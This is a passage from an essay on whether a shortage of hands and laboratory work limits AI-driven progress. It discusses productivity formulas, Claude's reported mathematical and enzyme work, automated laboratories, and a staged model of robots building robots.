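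The formula assumes that every product still needs the same mixture of desk work and manual work, and that people move to wherever they are needed. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, of whom 37 do desk work and 63 do manual work, and every product takes both. If a machine takes over the desk work and the 37 stop working, output stays the same. Output rises by 59 percent only if all 37 learn manual jobs and do them as well as the people already there.

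Dingel and Neiman warned against using the 37 percent figure for this kind of calculation. In an article for the research network CEPR, they wrote that it shouldn't be used to estimate how much an economy would produce under lockdown, because jobs that people can do at home and jobs that they can't probably depend on each other.

In another respect the formula is too pessimistic, because a clever planner can reduce the amount of manual work. A furniture designer who replaces twelve screws with two clips saves the assembler most of the effort, though the assembler's hands move no faster. A chemist who chooses experiments well might need 10 of them instead of 100. If *q* is the share of the old manual work that is still necessary, the gain becomes

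*1 / ((1 − p) × q)*

When *p* is 0.37, output rises by a factor of 3.2 if *q* is one half, and by nearly 16 if *q* is one tenth. So the severity of the bottleneck depends less on how much manual work people do today than on how much of it intelligence can make unnecessary. Nobody has a good estimate of that share, and it must vary enormously between trades. Better design can remove most of the work of assembling a wardrobe, but it can't remove the need to wash a patient.

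### Proofs and enzymes

Mathematics requires almost no manual work, and machines have done very well at it. The best example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic worked out with Claude without anyone having to build or measure anything. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Other mathematicians ran several checking programs on the proof and confirmed it the day after Alpöge announced it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

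Williams wonders whether the intelligence behind such a proof extends far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding. If it doesn't, machines might do badly in laboratory sciences for reasons unrelated to hands. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* offers a simpler explanation, that checking a result is slower and more expensive in the life sciences. This fits Arvind Narayanan's point about feedback.

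In September 2026, Anthropic announced an enzyme system that Claude had found. The company's biologists had asked agents running Claude Mythos 5 to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents worked through a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for 21.5 hours without human help, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and filed 19 reports. One agent, reading raw DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats beside one of the enzymes. The layout resembled CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

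Finding out what the repeats do required someone to work in a laboratory. Anthropic's scientists found that the virus makes a set of short RNA molecules from the repeats, so they evidently have some use, but as of early October nobody knew what it was. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes the technical report's admission to having "not shown that the RT is active", where "RT" means the enzyme itself.

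Some biologists thought the machines had done the easy part. *Media Monitor* (2026) describes a widely shared post by one of them, who argued that the real discovery lies in working out what an odd cluster of genes does. The history of CRISPR supports this. Researchers in Japan noticed its repeats in 1987, but twenty years passed before an experiment showed that bacteria use them to fight viruses, and another five before biologists turned the system into a gene editor. But hardly anyone was working on the question for much of that time, so the need for hands-on experiments explains only part of the delay. A few weeks is also a short time to go without an answer to a question of this kind.

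Anthropic's claim to have found the system first is also in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told the *New York Times* that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than one. They had published nothing, but had shared unpublished work with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) quotes him telling CNN, "It is essentially the same finding." Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work. He finds it more plausible that people guided the search more than the company's account suggests. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists cannot read those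 conversations.

Outsiders cannot settle this while Mestre's work remains unpublished. If he is right, the case is weaker evidence of what machines can discover alone. Its relevance to whether machines need hands is much the same either way, since four years of human study had not produced a published account of what the system does.

### A laboratory with no one at the bench

Experiments don't always require human hands. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The model designed mixtures of chemicals for making a protein outside living cells. Robots made them and measured how much protein each produced, and the model used the results to design the next batch. Over six rounds the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the protein ended up costing 40 percent less to produce than with the best earlier method. People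 still had to handle the reagents and improve the procedures.

None of the robots needed anything like a human hand, because engineers had put every liquid in a standard-size plate where the machines could find it. Factories arrange work for their machines in roughly the same way. Such an arrangement would help much less with dissecting a mouse. The project improved only one process for making one protein, and both companies had a commercial reason to publicise it.

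In Anthropic's work on protein design, Claude designed small proteins that stick to a chosen target, as many drugs do, and outside laboratories tested them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, the model chose where on the target each protein should attach, ran existing design programs and screened the candidates. In one set-up it could use up to 12,500 hours of processor time within 48 hours, equivalent to running about 260 Nvidia H100 chips continuously. Protein engineers have traditionally needed months for each target.

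Once designing proteins takes two days, making and testing them becomes a larger part of the job. Adaptyv Bio, a protein-testing company with a commercial interest in this prediction, expects AI systems to send thousands of designs at a time to automated laboratories and learn from the measurements. Such a system would still have to wait for cells to grow, and better hands would not shorten this or many other delays in biology.

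### Borrowing hands

Anthropic says that human scientists perform all of its laboratory work, so the division of labour in its enzyme project was much like the one in Ma and Narayanan's thought experiment, where a cooperative person carries out an agent's instructions.

Borrowing a person's hands works well because the person supplies the dexterity. Like a manager or a general, the machine can give a short instruction, such as "button the shirt," without specifying the force on each fingertip. The person, who has buttoned shirts since childhood, handles the touch, control and recovery from slips that are so hard for robots.

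However, instructions are a poor substitute for practice. An AI system could talk a stranger through changing a tyre, but not through removing an appendix, because surgery takes manual skill that the stranger hasn't developed. For highly skilled manual work, the machine has to rely on the few people who can already do it, and they probably have little time to spare.

A single brilliant system could easily hire a hundred technicians to act as its hands. But if companies ran ten million copies of it, each with experiments to do, they would compete for the same technicians, and wages would rise until most of the experiments were no longer worth the cost. Training more technicians would help, but it takes time. This seems to be the most serious weakness in the reply that machines can borrow human hands, and it matters most to people who expect a singularity, because they expect vast numbers of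 machines.

A machine could also persuade people to help, sometimes without pay, as volunteers already do for churches, political parties and open-source software projects. But persuasion doesn't add to the hours people have available, and those who agree to help can change their minds. Depending on people therefore gives them a veto that they would not have over a machine with its own hands.

### Robots that build robots

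A machine might need to borrow hands only until it had designed some. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, researchers at Forethought, an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued that an explosion in intelligence could lead to an industrial one, in which robots build factories that build more robots. They expect it to go through three stages:

1. AI systems direct human workers, and physical output grows about tenfold within a few years.
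2. Robots replace the workers. With roughly today's physical technology, robots and the factories that make them could double in number about once a year.
3. Very small machines build things from the molecular scale up, and eventually double in days or weeks.

The first stage applies the reply about borrowed hands to a whole economy. Suppose all the desk workers among the 100 in the earlier example moved to manual work. There would then be 1.59 times as many manual workers, so each would have to produce about 6.3 times as much as before to reach a tenfold increase. Good instructions could surely help, since people often do jobs badly because they lack advice. But advice alone would not let a farm worker with a scythe harvest as much as one with a combine harvester. The first stage therefore seems to need a great many new machines as well as better management, and people would have to build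 those machines while doing everything else.

The second stage requires robots that can do nearly everything factory workers, miners and electricians do. Robots that fold trousers successfully two times in five are far from that. The robots this stage needs might not have to be humanlike, though. AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* criticises the "cartoonish" picture of humanoids taking over from people in factories. Someone designing a factory from scratch can avoid most tasks that need fingers, just as Ginkgo's engineers could put every liquid in a standard plate. Repairs are harder to avoid, because machines break in ways nobody planned for.

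If the number of robots doubled every year, one thousand robots would become about a billion in twenty years. Each robot would have to produce, on average, one more robot a year, along with that robot's share of the mines, power stations and chip factories. Whichever of these took longest to double would limit growth. If robots could double everything else in a year but needed three years to double the supply of chips, the number of robots would also double every three years once the spare chips had run out.

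Sceptics can point to many slow physical processes. Opening a mine often takes more than ten years, and chip factories depend on equipment that only a few companies in the world can make. A government in a hurry could shorten the delays caused by permits and finance, but robots could speed up exploration, drilling and construction only if there were already a lot of them. A very intelligent designer might find substitutes for scarce materials but would have to test them, and a test of whether an alloy lasts ten years can't be sped up much.

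Heat is a firmer but more distant limit. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much from sunlight, or 120,000 terawatts. An industry that started at today's energy use and doubled it every year would reach that level in about thirteen years. The planet would become unbearably hot well before then unless the factories moved into space, so growth at that pace on Earth would have to stop within about a decade. By then the industry could be a thousand times its present size.

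The third stage is the most speculative, but living things show that fast copying is physically possible. A population of fruit flies with enough food can double its mass every one to three days. Flies do this using rotting fruit, without mines or chip factories, and no engineer knows how to build a machine that does anything similar. But flies don't do industrial work, and nobody knows whether something that copies itself so quickly could, because the technology doesn't exist yet.

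If Davidson and Hadshar are even roughly right, a lack of hands would delay a superior intellect by years rather than permanently. The gap would matter, as Moore argues, but Moore would be wrong to treat it as lasting. Davidson and Hadshar's argument depends on machines learning enough dexterity to keep a factory running, so it doesn't show that dexterity is unimportant.

### Signs that hands are the limit

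If manual work were the bottleneck, electricians, nurses, laboratory technicians and other manual workers should earn more in many countries, while the pay of people who work entirely at a computer stagnated or fell. A rise in one trade would be weak evidence, since wages also depend on things like immigration and retirement. Laboratories would also accumulate promising designs that nobody had time to test.

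A direct comparison would be better evidence. A company with several similar laboratories could give one a more capable model, give another twice as many technicians, and leave a third unchanged. If the extra technicians led to more confirmed discoveries than the better model did, the shortage of hands would be limiting discovery more than the model's ability. If the better model led to more, perhaps by choosing fewer and better experiments, then intelligence would still be making up for the shortage of hands. The company would have to count results that other laboratories could repeat, because counting experiments would favour the laboratory with more technicians.

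If neither change made much difference, the cause would probably be the time experiments take to run. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however many nurses work on it, and a seedling grows no faster when a more dexterous robot tends it. Much of the delay that makes AI's progress slower in medicine than in mathematics comes from cells, patients and regulators, though it could easily be mistaken for an effect of lacking hands. To separate the effect of waiting from the effect of lacking hands, the company could repeat the comparison on experiments that give an answer within an hour, where extra hands have the best chance of helping.
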